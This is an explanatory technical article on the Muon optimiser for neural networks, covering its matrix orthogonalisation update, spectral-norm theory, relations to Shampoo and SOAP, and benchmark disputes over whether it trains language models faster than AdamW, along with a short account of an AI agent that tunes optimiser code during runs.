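AdamW treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers and gives each one its own step size. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the fact that these numbers form a matrix and act together on the vectors that pass through it. Developers now use Muon to train most of the weights in several large language models, and theorists are still working out why it helps.

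### The update on a 2×2 matrix

Any matrix M is a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where the vectors vₖ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors uₖ. Multiplying a vector by M stretches its part along vₖ by the singular value σₖ and turns that part to point along uₖ. In matrix form, M = UΣVᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. For each hidden weight matrix W with gradient G, one step of Muon does the following:

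1. Add the gradient to a decaying sum of past gradients, M ← μM + G, where μ is often 0.95.
2. Replace the nonzero singular values of M by ones, which gives O = UVᵀ.
3. Multiply O by a factor c that depends on the matrix's shape, and update the weights with W ← W − η(cO + λW).

Suppose M has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). It scales vectors along (1, 1) by 10 and vectors along (1, −1) by 0.1, so its singular values are 10 and 0.1. The table compares three possible updates, leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign.

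| Update | Rows of the update | Size along (1, 1) | Size along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Sign descent, the simplified model of Adam, does not move in the weak direction because all four entries of M are positive. Muon moves equally far in both directions.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates O with Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here about 10, to get a matrix X. It then repeats

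X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c′(XXᵀ)²X.

The product XXᵀX has the same singular vectors as X, with each singular value cubed. One iteration therefore turns each singular value x into ax + bx³ + c′x⁵ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimiser in models with latent attention and mixture-of-experts layers, uses five iterations with the standard coefficients a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c′ = 2.0315.

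| Iteration | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.721 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.090 | 1.093 |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.699 |

The singular values never settle at one, but their ratio falls from 100 to almost 1. Jordan and colleagues found that errors of up to about 0.3 did not harm training, so they chose coefficients that raise small singular values quickly. Extremely small values still stay small because five iterations multiply them by at most about 485, which raises 0.00001 to only about 0.005.

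For an n × n matrix, one Newton–Schulz iteration takes at most 6n³ operations, while the forward and backward passes through the same matrix take 6n²B for a batch of B tokens. Five iterations therefore increase the computation by a fraction of at most 5n/B, or about 1% at a width of 4,096 and a batch size of 2 million tokens.

Equalising the singular values amplifies weak directions whether they contain signal or noise, which makes the averaging in step 1 important. At μ = 0.95, averaging reduces independent noise by a factor of about 6 relative to a steady gradient.

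### Scaling and the weights left to AdamW

If W has A rows and B columns, the entries of O have a root mean square of 1/√max(A, B), so updates to larger matrices have smaller entries. The Chinese company Moonshot AI therefore sets c = 0.2√max(A, B), which gives every update entries of about 0.2, close to the typical size under AdamW. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, c is 12.8. According to PyTorch's documentation, Muon with this scaling can reuse a learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18 instead of 0.2.

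PyTorch also offers Jeremy Bernstein's factor, √(A/B), which comes from theory. For square matrices it equals one at every width, so the largest possible change in the layer's output does not depend on width, as µP requires. Moonshot's factor grows as √n with width n, so the learning rate would have to shrink as 1/√n to meet the same requirement.

In the repository *Muon optimizer*, Jordan recommends Muon only for the hidden layers' weight matrices, and AdamW for the token embeddings, the output layer and all scalar and vector parameters, such as normalisation factors. There is a theoretical reason to treat the embeddings differently, as µP does, but Jordan and colleagues used AdamW for the output layer because it worked better in experiments.

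### From speed contests to large models

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Switching from AdamW to Muon in October 2024 increased training speed by 35%. The record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes in roughly a year, according to varunneal, though contestants also improved other parts of the training code.

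A contest of this kind guards against a poorly tuned baseline. Each AdamW step takes less time than a Muon step, so if better settings made AdamW learn as much per step as Muon, any contestant could take the record by switching back to AdamW. But the contest uses small models and short runs.

In 2025, Moonshot AI tested Muon at larger scale and estimated that it could match AdamW with about 52% of the training compute. The company then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights that uses 3 billion for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. The team found weight decay essential at this scale. Because the largest singular value of the update cO is about c, weight decay with coefficient λ keeps the largest singular value of the weight matrix W below roughly c/λ in the long run.

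*Muon* reports a similar saving. Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute to reach a given loss, and its advantage grew with batch size. Both estimates depend on how well the researchers tuned AdamW. The developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 adopted Muon, which shows that it works on models with more than a trillion weights. However, these runs do not measure a saving, because there are no matching AdamW runs to compare them with. Hugging Face rejected Muon for SmolLM3 after its test runs diverged.

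### Steepest descent in the spectral norm

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) extends the argument that leads to sign descent from vectors to matrices. If an update ΔW may have a spectral norm of at most η, the update that lowers the loss most to first order is −ηUVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the gradient. To first order, this update lowers the loss by η times the sum of the gradient's singular values.

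The spectral norm suits a weight matrix because it limits how much an update can change the layer's output. Take a linear layer with n inputs, n outputs and squared error averaged over the outputs, and suppose the input vectors have length √n, as they do after normalisation. Bernstein and Newhouse prove that

f(W + ΔW) ≤ f(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½‖ΔW‖²,

where ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm. This is a descent lemma with a smoothness constant of 1 at every width.

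The lemma covers one linear layer, and no such constant holds over the whole loss of a Transformer. The argument also explains the direction of Muon's steps but not their length. The step that minimises the bound is UVᵀ times the sum of the gradient's singular values, so it shrinks as the gradient shrinks. Muon leaves this factor out and relies on the learning-rate schedule to set the step length.

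Steepest descent by itself also does not explain Muon's speed. In the 2×2 example, if M is the gradient and each update has spectral norm η, the loss falls by 10.1η under Muon, 10.001η under gradient descent and 10η under sign descent. The immediate gain is about 1%, so any large benefit has to come in later steps, from progress in the weak direction.

When the gradient has many directions, the immediate gain can be larger. Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy studied in 2025 when spectral updates help, by looking at the decrease in loss layer by layer. For one linear layer with squared error, comparing the guaranteed decreases takes only a few lines. Let σₖ be the singular values of the gradient, and let sₖ be those of the matrix X whose columns are the layer's inputs, with s₁ the largest. The curvature term is half the sum of the squared entries of ΔW·X. That sum is at most s₁² times the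 sum of the squared entries of ΔW, and also at most Σsₖ² times the squared spectral norm of ΔW. Minimising each bound gives guaranteed decreases of

Σσₖ² / (2s₁²) for a gradient step

(Σσₖ)² / (2Σsₖ²) for a spectral step.

The spectral guarantee is better if

(Σσₖ)² / Σσₖ² > Σsₖ² / s₁².

The left side measures how evenly the gradient is spread over its directions. It is 1.02 in the 2×2 example, and about 34 for 1,000 singular values that fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The right side is small when a few directions dominate the inputs. It is at most 2 if half of the inputs' total squared length lies along one shared direction. Spectral updates should therefore help most when the inputs are concentrated in a few directions and the gradient is not. But this only compares the single-step guarantees of spectral updates and plain gradient descent, so it cannot explain an advantage over Adam.

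### Shampoo and SOAP

Muon is closely related to Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018. For each weight matrix, Shampoo accumulates two matrices of squared gradients and uses them to rescale the update from both sides:

L ← L + GGᵀ

R ← R + GᵀG

W ← W − ηL^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

Bernstein and Newhouse show that if L and R contain only the current gradient, this update is exactly −ηUVᵀ. The singular value 10 is multiplied by 100^(−1/4) ≈ 0.316 on each side, which gives 1, and 0.1 is multiplied by 3.16 on each side, which also gives 1. Muon without momentum is therefore Shampoo without accumulating past gradients, and Newton–Schulz iterations greatly reduce the computation it needs.

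SOAP, which Nikhil Vyas and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs Adam in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of L and R. In these coordinates, the example matrix is diagonal, with entries 10 and 0.1. Adam's first step turns both diagonal entries into ones, and rotating back gives the same update as Muon. SOAP therefore avoids sign descent's weakness on the rotated quadratic, where the steep and flat directions did not line up with individual weights.

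Over many steps, Shampoo and SOAP differ from Muon because they track past squared gradients in each direction and can take shorter steps where gradients have been large. Muon stores only the momentum, one extra number per weight, compared with two for Adam.

### Rare associations

A weight matrix can store associations, such as the one between a country and its capital, as a sum of terms uₖvₖᵀ that each turn an input vₖ into an output uₖ. If the vectors are perpendicular and the associations are equally far from being learned, the gradient's singular values are proportional to how often each association occurs in the data. The 2×2 matrix then describes two associations, one 100 times as common as the other. SGD learns the rare one 100 times more slowly, whereas Muon learns both at the same speed.

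Shuche Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this explains Muon's advantage on text, where a few associations are common and most are rare. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2025 result as showing that Muon learns the rare cases better when data are heavy-tailed.

The example also shows that Muon should beat Adam when associations share weights. Sign descent misses the rare association only because both are spread over the same four weights. If each had its own weight, the matrix would be diagonal, and sign descent would learn both equally fast. This fits the usual practice of using Adam for embedding matrices and Muon for hidden ones. An embedding matrix has a separate row for every token, so Adam can already adjust to rare tokens there, while hidden matrices mix many associations in the same entries.

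Rare associations may not fully explain Muon's advantage over Adam. A similar argument about rare words seemed to explain Adam's advantage over SGD until the June 2026 study found a similar gap on DNA, where the four bases are almost equally common. Muon could be tested in the same way, by comparing it with Adam on data whose associations are equally frequent.

### Features that transfer

Learning weak directions could also improve the model's internal representations. Ruan and colleagues trained image classifiers with 11 and 22 million weights and language models with 124 and 354 million. They tested the models on corrupted images and text, and on new tasks after further training. Models trained with Muon did better on both kinds of test than models trained with Adam, and the image classifiers also did better than those trained with SGD.

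Two measurements of the models' hidden states supported this. Simple classifiers applied to the hidden states of a Muon model separated the correct answer from the others by a wider margin at nearly every layer. The hidden states also had a higher effective rank, meaning their variation was spread over more directions. For example, singular values of 10 and 0.1 give an effective rank close to 1, while two equal singular values give 2.

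The experiments gave each optimiser the same training budget, so Muon's better features could partly result from faster training. The paper's theorem instead compares the optimisers at equal training loss, and Muon still has the larger margin and the higher effective rank. But the theorem covers only a one-layer classifier, in which every class has one component shared with related classes and one of its own.

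### The loss of a simplicity bias

Learning everything at once can also be a disadvantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon that uses exact singular vectors and no momentum. In a two-layer linear network, the strength of each component is a product of two weights. Gradient descent from small initial weights takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a component of final size s, so the network learns strong components first and moves gradually from simple to more complex solutions. Simplified Muon increases both weights at a constant speed, so their product grows as t² and the component takes time proportional to √s.

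| Final size of component | Relative time, gradient descent | Relative time, simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 |

A similar proof for linear attention shows that gradient descent learns one head at a time, while simplified Muon learns all of them together.

The gradual order can help a network find structure that different tasks share. In one experiment, a linear network translated the same four numbers between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD learned a shared representation that also worked for the other 35. Simplified Muon reached an equally low training loss but failed on most of those 35.

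In another experiment, a two-layer Transformer with softmax attention learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the trained step of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did badly on −2.

SGD's bias towards simplicity is not always an advantage, because SGD learns the dominant feature first, whether or not it is useful. When Dragutinović and colleagues added a misleading pixel to images of handwritten digits, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did if the pixel was faint, but Muon did better if the pixel was bright.

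This evidence does not show that switching from AdamW to Muon harms a language model. The main comparisons are with SGD, which nobody knows how to use for large-scale language-model training, and the tasks are small and withhold part of the data by design. The results also conflict less with those of Ruan and colleagues than they first appear to. In both papers, Muon spreads learning over more directions, which helps when a new task needs one of the weak directions and hurts when a few shared directions would have been enough.

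### The November 2026 theorem

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse Muon on a Transformer with softmax attention in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*. Their model has one layer with one head. For a context of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, ending in the token q, it computes

aⱼ = softmax of the scores xⱼᵀW₂q

prediction = softmax(W₁ Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ).

W₁ merges the value and output matrices, and W₂ merges the key and query matrices. Both start at zero, and Muon trains them in two separate phases.

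In the first phase, every context contains a single token, so attention has nothing to choose between. Each of the K tokens in the vocabulary has its own fixed successor, and W₁ has to learn which one. The gradient is always a multiple of the same matrix, whose nonzero singular values are all equal. Each step therefore raises the logit of the correct successor above every other logit by exactly the learning rate. When the steps add up to Δ, the loss is

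log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−Δ)).

With 64 tokens and Δ = 10, that is 0.003. The theorem also shows that after the first update, W₁ has the largest logit gap possible for its spectral norm. This has little to do with Muon in particular, because the gradient's singular values are already equal, so Muon's step differs from that of ordinary gradient descent only in length.

The second phase freezes W₁ and trains W₂ on longer contexts. Each context contains one correct token, whose successor is the required prediction, and attention has to select it. The margin is the smallest gap, over all training contexts, between the score of the correct token and that of any other token. Doubling W₂ doubles the margin without changing the ranking of the tokens, so Wu and colleagues divide the margin by the spectral norm of W₂. They prove that with a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, this normalised margin approaches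 its largest possible value, with a remaining gap of order (1 + log t)/√t. The loss approaches the limit set by the first phase, and the excess shrinks roughly as e^(−C√t) for some constant C.

The trained model can also handle new contexts. Suppose that, for the same final token q, training on one context makes W₂ score A above B, and training on another makes it score B above C. W₂ will then score A above C in a context that was not in the training data, because each token's score does not depend on the other tokens.

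| Assumption | Typical language model |
|---|---|
| One layer, one head | Dozens of layers, each with many heads |
| Merged matrices, trained one after the other | Separate matrices, trained together |
| Orthonormal embeddings, so the vocabulary is no larger than the width | About 100,000 tokens at a width of 4,096 |
| The correct token is in every context, at least as often as any other token | The next word can depend on several words, or on none in particular |
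| A single W₂ can rank the correct token first in every training context | Unknown |
| Exact gradients and singular vectors | Random batches and five Newton–Schulz iterations |
| Muon trains the output matrix, as part of W₁ | AdamW trains the output matrix |

The proof also needs a very long first phase. With N training contexts, a sufficient value of Δ is 2N(K − 1) log K, which is about 537,000 for the 1,024 contexts and 64 tokens in the paper's experiments. A gap of 10 already gives the correct successor a probability of 99.7%, so the actual requirement may be far lower. Small departures from orthonormal embeddings did not change the pattern of results in the experiments.

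### Does the theorem separate Muon from Adam?

The theorem shows that the two optimisers approach different solutions, but it does not establish that Muon is faster or more accurate. Under the same assumptions about the data, an appendix shows that Adam's loss also approaches the limit set by its first phase and that its attention concentrates on the correct token in every training context, so the same chains of preferences apply to new contexts.

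Muon maximises the margin under the spectral norm of W₂, while Adam maximises it under the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In experiments with 20,000 steps, each optimiser came closer to the largest margin under its own norm.

The proven rates look much better for Muon than for Adam. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, the bound on Adam's excess loss falls only as 1/√t, and the gap in its margin as 1/log t. However, the analysis keeps Adam's small constant ε fixed while the gradients shrink towards zero. Once the gradients are far below ε, Adam divides every entry by almost the same number and behaves like gradient descent, so its steps shrink with the gradients. Muon's steps shrink only with the learning rate schedule.

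The faster rate does not require the matrix structure. The same appendix proves a rate of the same form for a family of methods that includes normalised gradient descent with momentum, which keeps the direction of the averaged gradient and fixes only the step length. All these results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that Adam is slower.

A large margin relative to the spectral norm could still be useful because it protects the ranking of tokens against small changes in the query. The spectral norm limits how much such changes can alter the attention scores. This would be consistent with the robustness Ruan and colleagues measured, but their models had many layers and were trained on uncorrupted data, and neither paper tests whether attention margins cause the robustness.

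## Why training recipes are found by experiment

Muon was developed in a speed contest, and the theorems about it came later. Most other parts of the recipe have a similar history. Engineers keep working this way because tuning can find values that theory does not provide, and because it is hard to show that one optimiser is better than another, even with careful experiments.

### Methods with proofs and methods without

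In *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, Mark Schmidt recalls that in the early 2010s, methods with good theory were also achieving the best results in practice. In 2012 Nicolas Le Roux, Schmidt and Francis Bach published a variance-reduction method that stores the latest gradient for every training example and uses the average of the stored gradients for each step. As the weights settle, the stored gradients become accurate and the noise in each step goes to zero. The method can therefore keep a constant learning rate and still converge exponentially on suitable convex losses. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD.

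Variance-reduction methods worked well on models with fixed features, such as logistic regression. Deep networks change their features as they train, and Adam worked far better on them. Variance reduction also relies on returning to the same examples, whereas a language model may see most of its text only once.

Schmidt contrasts these methods with four that spread without a sound proof.

| Part of the recipe | Origin, according to Schmidt |
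|---|---|
| Adam | A course project at the University of Toronto |
| Cosine decay | The circling movement of growing plant roots |
| AdamW | An attempt to stop regularisation from hurting results late in training |
| Muon | The NanoGPT speedrun and suggestions from Twitter users |

Before AdamW, engineers regularised Adam by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam divided the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so a weight whose √v was a thousand times larger decayed about a thousand times more slowly. AdamW keeps the decay out of this division. Reviewers rejected the AdamW paper three times before accepting it. The final meta-review, which Schmidt quotes, says that earlier versions "suffered from a lack of theoretical justification". The reviewers in effect accepted replication in place of a proof, since by then many other groups had confirmed the improvement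 and some had offered explanations for it.

The two kinds of method are more closely related than this history suggests. Adam's scaling goes back to AdaGrad, which has guarantees for online learning. Muon without momentum is a form of spectral descent, which David Carlson and colleagues applied to deep networks in 2015. The speedrun produced a fast way to compute the update and evidence that it was worth using on Transformers.

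### Measuring a speed-up

Researchers have proposed many replacements for Adam. In a 2021 benchmark by Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig, the newer methods did not consistently beat it. The 2024 AlgoPerf competition had a similar result in its self-tuning track, where only schedule-free AdamW beat the baseline. A variant of Shampoo won the other track, but according to Mark Schmidt it needed heavy tuning for each task.

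Papers on new optimisers nevertheless claim to train language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested such claims by comparing AdamW with ten other optimisers. Their models had 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, and most runs used 20 to 160 training tokens per weight. For each model size, they fitted AdamW's final loss after D tokens with the formula

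L(D) = αD^(−B) + β.

The formula gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss. If the other optimiser used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

This measure turns small differences in loss into large differences in speed. Suppose AdamW reaches a loss of 3.28, and the part of the loss above 2 falls as D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of training data. Training on 10% more data would then lower the loss by only 0.036. In one of the searches by Wen and colleagues, changing AdamW's warmup and batch size lowered its loss by 0.035. A researcher who did not tune those two settings could therefore credit a rival optimiser with a speed-up of about 10% that came entirely from AdamW's poor tuning.

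The choice of measure also affects how large a difference seems. In his slides *Training LLMs*, Orvieto (2026) reports that sign descent with momentum closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam after heavy tuning. He estimates that it was still 25% slower than Adam.

### Weak baselines

Many papers took their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe, which uses a learning rate of 0.0006 for models with about 100 million weights. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone could double AdamW's speed. The best rate in one of their searches was 0.008, about 13 times higher. A claimed twofold speed-up may therefore be due entirely to a badly tuned baseline.

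Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because different optimisers may need different settings. Lion, a sign-based optimiser, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing runs before they finish is also unreliable, because the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate decays.

Some confounders have little to do with the optimiser. The paper introducing Sophia, an optimiser that uses estimates of curvature, reported a twofold speed-up over AdamW, even after tuning AdamW's learning rate. But the software used in its experiments did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

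### Does the advantage shrink with scale?

After careful tuning, no optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, were matrix-based, but their advantage shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was 66.98, slightly below AdamW's 67.15. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from the smaller runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight.

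*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) gives a different explanation for shrinking gains. The speed-up stayed close to 1.4 when the learning rate followed µP and weight decay scaled as 1/width, but it quickly diminished when the settings did not scale properly with model size. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for their largest models from fitted curves, and they describe checking those curves against a full search only for AdamW. Muon's settings may therefore have been further from the best ones than AdamW's were.

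In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a variant called MuonH replaces weight decay with a fixed size for the weight matrices. Its advantage grew with the length of training.

| Study | Optimiser | Number of weights | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best matrix-based methods | 130 million | 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best matrix-based methods | 300 to 520 million | About 1.3 |
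| Wen and colleagues | Muon and SOAP | 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |
| *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* | Muon, SOAP and Shampoo | 190 million to 1.4 billion | About 1.4 |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* | MuonH | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 |

MuonH also finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's on a model with 8 billion weights. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that the advantage disappears near that size, because the researchers chose both optimisers' settings by hand and the prediction was based on a different version of Muon.

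### Two careful benchmarks that disagree

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) is another large comparison, published in the same month as Wen and colleagues' study. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights. On their largest models, the best optimisers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, and MARS, which combines variance reduction with adaptive updates. Both beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than MARS.

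Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the disagreement. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens per batch, which favours methods that average out noise. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The difference seems to come from hardware, since Wen and colleagues had 128 processors to keep busy and Semenov and colleagues mostly used one to eight. But Semenov and colleagues also used batches of a million tokens for their 720-million-weight models, and MARS and AdEMAMix still performed best. For those runs, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates, which were well below the best rates they had found in their own searches.

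The two teams also differ over SOAP. Wen and colleagues list its developers among the few who tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and measured a speed-up close to the 1.4 times that the developers claimed. Semenov and colleagues looked at settings that SOAP's developers had inherited from a public codebase, including very small weight decay and a final learning rate of 10% of the peak. With stronger weight decay, a lower final rate and no penalty on output logits, AdamW beat SOAP on a model with 583 million weights.

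Two researchers who agree on the losses can still disagree about which optimiser is faster. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon on two language models and two vision Transformers. Muon won every comparison when both optimisers trained on the same amount of data. When they were compared by training time, Muon still led on images but AdamW led on language, because Muon's update took more than half of the training time. In large runs with big batches, that share should be only a few per cent, so this result applies mainly to small models and to the unoptimised code in the test.

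The same study estimated that a single setting picked at random from a fixed list of candidates would give a result on average 13.66% worse than the best candidate for Muon and 7.52% worse for AdamW. For a team with little money for tuning, the optimiser that performs better at its best setting could therefore be the worse choice.

### What tuning buys

Tuning makes up for information that engineers would need to apply the theory but don't have. For example, the descent lemma's limit on the learning rate depends on quantities that aren't available to SGD during a run, but a learning-rate sweep finds a good value without them.

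Researchers have tried to automate the choice of step size for almost 70 years. In 1958 Harry Kesten proposed keeping the step size while the gradient has the same sign and reducing it when the sign changes. Schmidt concludes that methods for adjusting SGD's step size usually work badly in practice. The best fully automatic methods do well for a single run, but not as well as a tuned schedule. In a sweep, researchers compare settings by their final loss, which reflects everything that happens during the run, including effects that nobody understands.

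A sweep over every combination of settings soon takes too many runs to be practical. Wen and colleagues tuned eight settings for AdamW, and trying four values of each in every combination would take 65,536 runs. They instead changed one setting at a time, which takes about 24 new runs for each pass through the list but can miss values that work well only together.

The best value of one setting often depends on the others. Semenov and colleagues found that cosine decay suited most optimisers, while Muon did best with warmup-stable-decay. Lion beat AdamW only with a longer warmup. A new optimiser is therefore at a disadvantage when tested with a recipe developed for AdamW.

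Experiments on large models require much more computation. Training SmolLM3 took about 221,000 processor-hours, more than seven times as many as Semenov and colleagues used for all 2,900 of their models. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion weights, but developers of far larger models cannot repeat the final run to see whether another recipe would have worked better.

This also makes them cautious. A speed-up of 1.1 saves about 9% of the compute. That saving disappears, on average, if the new optimiser has a 9% chance of failing at the end of the run and forcing the team to start again with AdamW. Schmidt mentions, without naming it, a major language model that was released late because its developers had tried a new method. Hugging Face showed the same caution when it returned to AdamW for SmolLM3.

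The potential savings are still large. According to Wen and colleagues, pretraining accounted for more than 95% of the cost of the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3.

Leading laboratories publish little about their training recipes, so teams elsewhere have to repeat experiments that others have already run. Theorists also cannot test their explanations on the largest runs.

The cost of large runs also helps explain why µP became theory's clearest practical success. A formula for the learning rate saves little on a small model, because researchers can find the same value with a few short runs.

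### An agent that rewrites the optimiser

An optimiser normally follows rules that its designers fixed before the run. In *Towards Dynamic Interleaving Optimizers*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) relax this by switching between existing optimisers during training. Their method uses the current state of the weights to predict how well each optimiser would do next.

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., October 2026) uses an AI agent to rewrite the optimiser's source code during a training run. The agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5, monitors the training measurements and writes the update rule for each group of weights, keeping nothing from earlier runs. It can change schedules, respond to a loss spike or treat one part of the network differently from the rest.

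The experiments simulate the situation of a researcher who can do only one serious run and has no recipe tuned for the task. Bai, Liang and colleagues started with a language model with 162 million weights, for which contestants had tuned many recipes. They changed the task by cutting the batch size to a quarter or by training on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text. For comparison, they adapted five recipes from the contest, including versions of AdamW, Shampoo and Muon. The agent, which started from the tuned Muon recipe, matched or beat the best of the five on every task.

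It also improved on published recipes for image generation. On one model, it reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 2.18 to 1.83.

An experiment on a small Amharic language model helps show where the gains come from. The score is the number of bits needed to encode an unseen sentence, so lower is better.

| Starting recipe | Score without the agent | Score with the agent |
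|---|---|---|
| Published recipe | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Published recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 | 80.73 |

The agent improved the published recipe by 2.37 bits in one run, but a learning-rate sweep improved it by 2.59 bits. Starting from the recipe with the swept learning rate, the agent gained only another 0.16 bits. On this task, most of its benefit could have come from correcting a poor learning rate. The agent is still useful because it needed only one training run, plus the compute to run the language model, while a sweep takes several training runs.

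If agents like this become reliable, engineers will need theory less when choosing settings for a particular run. They will still not learn from the final loss why a change worked. The record of a run could help, since it shows what the agent changed, when, and what happened next. But a single run has no control, so if the agent lowers the learning rate and a spike subsides, researchers can't tell whether it would have subsided anyway. To check, they could save the weights before each change and continue training both with and without it. Doing this over many runs would give theorists a large set of controlled experiments, including some on changes that no human would have thought to try.

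### The dispute over theory's usefulness

While preparing his tutorial, Schmidt collected opinions on whether optimisation theory helps practitioners. Ben Recht, the most dismissive, said, "I'm skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". Marta Skreta said that she worries more about data, architecture and hyperparameters than about the optimiser. Jason Lee wants researchers to study existing algorithms in deep learning instead of proposing new ones.

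Others see some use for theory. James Martens considers it "still a bit relevant", mainly because it distinguishes gradient-dominated from noise-dominated training. Anastasios Kyrillidis thinks almost every modern technique fits somewhere on that scale. Martin Jaggi, a co-author of the benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, is pleasantly surprised that many classic optimisation questions have "moved front and center again".

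These positions conflict less than they seem to. Recht doubts that theory changes what engineers do, while Martens and Kyrillidis value it for organising what engineers already know. Schmidt sets a harder standard, saying that the "ultimate test of theory is whether it affects practice". He concedes that theorists should have predicted the need for normalisation before engineers discovered it, and blames their failure to do so on the field's long concentration on models with fixed features.

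By that standard, the older theory has had some delayed successes. Variance reduction did little for deep learning for about a decade, until MARS revived it and came second in the largest runs of one of the two 2025 benchmarks. Schmidt suggests that it might help with large batches because the theory limits the step size according to the sharpest single batch, and the sharpest batch becomes more like the average as batches grow.

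Theorists have also started to improve on Muon. In a talk announced by the Optimization × AI Forum (2026), Weijie Su approximates the loss after one step with a quadratic that includes the layer's inputs, and finds that standard Muon does not account for how unevenly those inputs are spread across directions. Correcting for this gives Newton-Muon, which reached the target loss on GPT-2 in 6% fewer steps and about 4% less time. Theory led directly to a better optimiser here, but the 6% gain is smaller than the one AdamW can get from tuning its warmup and batch size.

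## What a comprehensive theory would have to cover

Newton-Muon improves one optimiser, and µP is a set of rules for changing a few settings as a model gets wider. A comprehensive theory would predict the course of a training run from the network, the data and the whole training recipe together.

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that such a theory is emerging and named it learning mechanics. The 14 researchers include Jeremy Cohen, who led the first experiments on the edge of stability, and Nikhil Ghosh, who studied why learning rates transfer between models. They compare training to motion in physics, with the weights as the moving object and the gradients as the forces.

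### Averages instead of worst cases

Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness, in typical neural network training runs. Physicists make similar predictions when they calculate the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount without following individual molecules. A worst-case bound can be correct even if every real network stays far from it. The prediction that sharpness settles near 2/η, by contrast, could fail in any experiment, so we learn more about real training when it holds.

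They think this is feasible because researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient, so the difficulty lies in the system's complexity. They set seven requirements for the theory. The last column of the table pairs each requirement with a result from the earlier sections that does not meet it.

| Requirement | Meaning | A result that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Starts from the network, data and update rule | Central flows take the rate of sharpening from the network during training |
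| Mathematical | Makes quantitative statements | The river-valley picture gives no length for the decay |
| Predictive | Makes claims that simple experiments can check | The model of the Adam–SGD crossover was fitted to experiments afterwards |
| Comprehensive | Covers training, internal representations and final weights together | µP covers settings, but not what the network learns |
| Intuitive | Gives simple insight | DeepSeek's power laws for settings only summarise experiments |
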